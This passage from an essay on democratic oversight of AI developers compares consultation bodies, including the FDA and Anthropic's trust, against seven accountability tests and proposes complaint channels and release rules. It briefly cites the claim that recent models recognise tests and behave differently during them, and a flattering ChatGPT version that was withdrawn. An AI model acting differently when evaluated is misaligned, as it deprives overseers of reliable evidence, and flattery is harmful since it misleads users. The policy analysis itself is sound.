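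A developer's overall adoption rate can rise even as people lose influence. Suppose it receives 900 suggestions it finds acceptable and 100 unwelcome ones, each from a different critic. If 90 of those critics give up the next year, and the developer adopts 270 of the acceptable suggestions and rejects the ten unwelcome ones that remain, it will have adopted 270 of 910 suggestions, or 29.7 per cent. A rival that adopts 90 of 900 acceptable suggestions and 20 of 100 unwelcome ones has a rate of 11 per cent. The rival looks less than half as responsive, although it adopted a fifth of the unwelcome suggestions and the first developer adopted none.

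The second rate depends on which suggestions count as unwelcome, and the developer has every reason to say that none do. An independent reviewer could sort the suggestions before the developer responds, by asking whether each would cost the developer money, delay a release or limit its leaders' discretion. The developer would have to publish the full list so that others could check the sorting, along with its reasons for rejecting suggestions, because some of the 100 may be bad ideas. The one success also needs checking, in case the developer had already planned the change.

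Neither rate includes suggestions people never make. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked above all for small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was available, and assumed that a small request had a better chance. Had they known free health insurance was possible, she writes, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. In China, fear can also keep people from suggesting what they want.

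### Four bodies, seven tests

The next table applies the tests to a Chinese legislative contact point, OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and a statutory regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI.

| Test | Contact point | OpenAI's survey | Anthropic's trust | FDA |
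|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | Local officials | OpenAI | The trustees pick their successors | The president, with the Senate's consent for the commissioner |
| Who sets the agenda | The legislature's drafters | OpenAI | Mostly the company and its board | Congress, through laws on what companies must submit |
| Reasons | Not owed to the person who made the suggestion | Published by choice | Not owed to the public | Decision summaries, which people can challenge in court |
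| Binding | No | No | Only its choice of directors | Yes |
| Punishing or removing leaders | No | No | Can remove the directors it elects, but not the chief executive | Can take products off the market, but cannot dismiss executives |
| Information and association | Organised critics risk detention | OpenAI supplies the examples, but critics can organise | The company supplies most information, but critics can organise | Companies must supply test data, anyone can report harm, and critics can organise |
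| Who can abolish it | The congress that set it up | OpenAI | Uncertain, but founders and employees together can overrule it | Congress |

The contact point and the survey have almost the same answers down to the last two rows. The main difference is that OpenAI's critics can organise. Anthropic's trust has more formal power than either, but the public has no access to it.

The FDA does best, and an outside assessment supports this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies six questions from political theory to six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to developers' voluntary promises. Rost rates the FDA strong on accountability because it sees the evidence before a product is sold, must defend its decisions before advisory committees and Congress, and can order recalls. He made all the ratings himself and warns that another analyst might disagree on borderline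 cases.

The FDA has its own weaknesses. Fees from device makers pay for part of its reviews, and the president can dismiss the commissioner. Its authority over devices does not cover a general chatbot or software that screens job applicants. Most of the AI it has authorised does one narrow task, such as reading a type of scan, which its reviewers can assess. They would find it much harder to assess a model that can do a wide range of tasks.

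A developer could improve on these four by combining parts of them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests a council of stakeholders with a seat on the company's board, and describes a "golden share" that lets an outside body stop particular violations of the company's mission. A council chosen by lottery from the public could hold such a share, with the power to block the release of a model that fails agreed safety tests. The council would pass the test on binding decisions, and would also pass the test on abolition if the company's charter required its consent to cancel the share. It would still need its own budget and experts, or it would know only what the company told it.

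### What to borrow from China

Chinese officials run consultations more regularly than AI developers do. A company or regulator could copy three of the officials' techniques without copying the Party's monopoly on power.

**Standing local contact points** would help people whom an occasional online survey misses, such as call-centre workers in Nairobi or families beside a planned data centre. A permanent office could follow how a model changes a worker's job over several years, which a one-off survey cannot do. Visitors would need to be free to raise their own subjects, and the office would have to publish every suggestion with the company's answer. Its host should be independent, perhaps a university or a trade union funded several years in advance, with no duty to promote company policy. Belgium's German-speaking region has a democratic version, in which a permanent citizens' council chooses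 subjects for assemblies selected by lottery and the regional parliament has to respond to their recommendations.

**Deadlines for replies** are common in Chinese administration, where the rules on petitions normally give an office 60 days to deal with a complaint. Deadlines produce replies, but the replies can be evasive. In the county forum experiment, pressure led to more evasive replies as well as more helpful ones. The person who complained, or an outsider, should therefore judge the reply, and a late or empty one should pass automatically to somebody with more power. The FDA has a similar rule. Anyone may petition it to act, and it must respond within 180 days. It can respond that it needs more time, but a petitioner can challenge a final refusal in court.

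**Complaints that reach a superior** work because the superior can punish the official, so complaints about a company's leaders need to go to a body outside the company. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a useful channel requires. People report their experiences with a particular AI system, and an organisation combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts when it finds one. The US vaccine reporting system does this for side effects. If one is reported more often than expected, as heart inflammation was after some Covid vaccines, officials investigate the link. Rejected job applicants could use such a channel only if they knew that a model had assessed them, so employers would have to tell them.

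Complaints on social media sometimes work without a formal reporting channel, as when they led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering version of ChatGPT. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault seemed to affect everyone and was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Complaints about a less striking fault that harms a small group may never spread. Dai and colleagues allow for a formal channel run by the developer, a business customer or an outsider. When a complaint concerns the developer's interests, only an outsider with power over the developer can act as a superior.

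### Do experts know better?

Some objections to public control are valid for some decisions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish the technical problem of building a constraint into a model from the question of what the constraint should be. The most obvious objection to public participation is that the public does not understand AI. Engineers do know far more than anyone else about how to build the constraint, but choosing it is a question of values. Reasonable people disagree about values and about how to find the right answer, so a company cannot justify its choice by proving it correct. A public decision can be justified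 instead by the fact that the people affected had a say.

Majority voting makes a group more reliable only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong. Supporters of voting sometimes cite the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each voter decides independently and has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority in the group of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters influence one another, that the same arithmetic applies to a panel of experts, and that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input, and adding safeguards against any company's monopoly over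 AI.

Medical regulation divides the work in this way. Elected legislators decided that devices must be safe and effective, and specialists judge whether a particular scanner is. Citizens' assemblies do something similar on a smaller scale by hearing experts before they decide. A day of this does not make people specialists, and Zeguo's participants still answered most factual questions wrongly at the end. But they only had to decide what they wanted from the budget and could leave building the sewers to engineers.

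### Speed and secrecy

Organisations often set participation aside as too slow, complex or costly, according to Tech Policy Press. An assembly takes months to organise, and developers sometimes release several models in that time. But the public does not have to debate every release if it has already settled the rules for releases. Similarly, once the FDA has approved a device maker's plan for future updates, the maker can carry out those updates without a new application.

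A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model should be free to withdraw it immediately and explain why afterwards. It should need permission only for a release that would be hard to undo. Waiting for permission might still delay a useful medical model by weeks. A developer that waits could also fall behind competitors that don't, so a government would have to require all developers to wait, ideally together with other governments.

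Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a full public account of how a model could help make a weapon might help somebody make one. *Democratising AI* (2023) partly resolves this by distinguishing wide access to AI from public control over it. Voters can insist that nobody publishes a dangerous model, just as they control nuclear weapons through their governments without seeing the designs. They need a representative with access to the secret and the power to act on it. Many parliaments have committees that oversee intelligence agencies in this way, though their members depend heavily on what the agencies show them.

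The developer should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish. An outside inspector could read the full version, approve each deletion and report how many were made and why. METR can already say publicly that Anthropic left something out, but it cannot make the company act.

Openness may also become less useful as models improve. Rost argues that a court could understand simple sentencing software if its maker had to disclose how it worked, but that recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even complete access to such a model might not reveal what it will do. He cannot tell from six cases whether oversight weakens because the models are more capable or because the rules for the most capable ones are mostly voluntary. In either case, a regulator needs the power to refuse a release until it has reliable evidence.

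Secrecy is hardest to reconcile with public control in military work. Abiri notes that Claude's constitution does not cover some specialised models, and that Anthropic told Time magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but argues that such limits should not depend on one chief executive's courage. A legislature could write them into a public law and keep the operational details secret.

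### Private choices and what developers should keep

Masley objects that majority voting can deny minorities things they value. He imagines a town where 80 per cent of people are Catholic and 10 per cent are Muslim, and where residents vote on every new building. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. Similarly, he argues, people who dislike chatbots should not be able to vote them away from the roughly one in four Americans who use them daily. He also doubts that voting would improve a model's answers, since a model that reflected the average American would be unsure about evolution.

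Masley is right about these cases, and Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, likewise opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. But the seven tests do not require a majority vote on everything. A right to reasons, an independent court and freedom to organise protect the Muslim residents from the other 90 per cent. Masley also thinks the public should have a say over AI that could spread powerful weapons or concentrate wealth and power among its developers.

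Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects people outside the company, when they cannot easily avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify a public process. Developers should therefore keep decisions that mostly affect themselves and customers who can leave, such as hiring, prices, app design, a chatbot's tone and fixing ordinary faults.

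Developers should also choose their technical methods, within any limits others set. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, consider the details of a model's architecture too specialised for the public to decide. They add that people may still care how the architecture affects a system's energy use or how well anyone can explain its answers. A regulator could cap energy use and let engineers decide how to meet the cap.

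An outside body should make the final decision on whether to release models that could help someone cause mass deaths, and whether to publish their weights. It should also decide whether software may help determine who gets a job, a welfare payment or a prison sentence. Bachmann and colleagues ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how to design it. Approval should not be permanent. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) proposes that cities include contract clauses that require them to review an AI system again after it changes.

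The two requests that OpenAI did not grant after its survey, for erotica and for tailored political messages, should be decided by different bodies. OpenAI can reasonably decide whether to offer erotica, subject to laws that protect children, because adults who dislike it can avoid it. A legislature should set the rules on tailored political messages, because voters have to live under the government those messages helped to elect. Other cases will be harder to place, and a developer that sorted them alone would be setting the agenda again. When an affected person disputes who should make a decision, a court or regulator should settle it.
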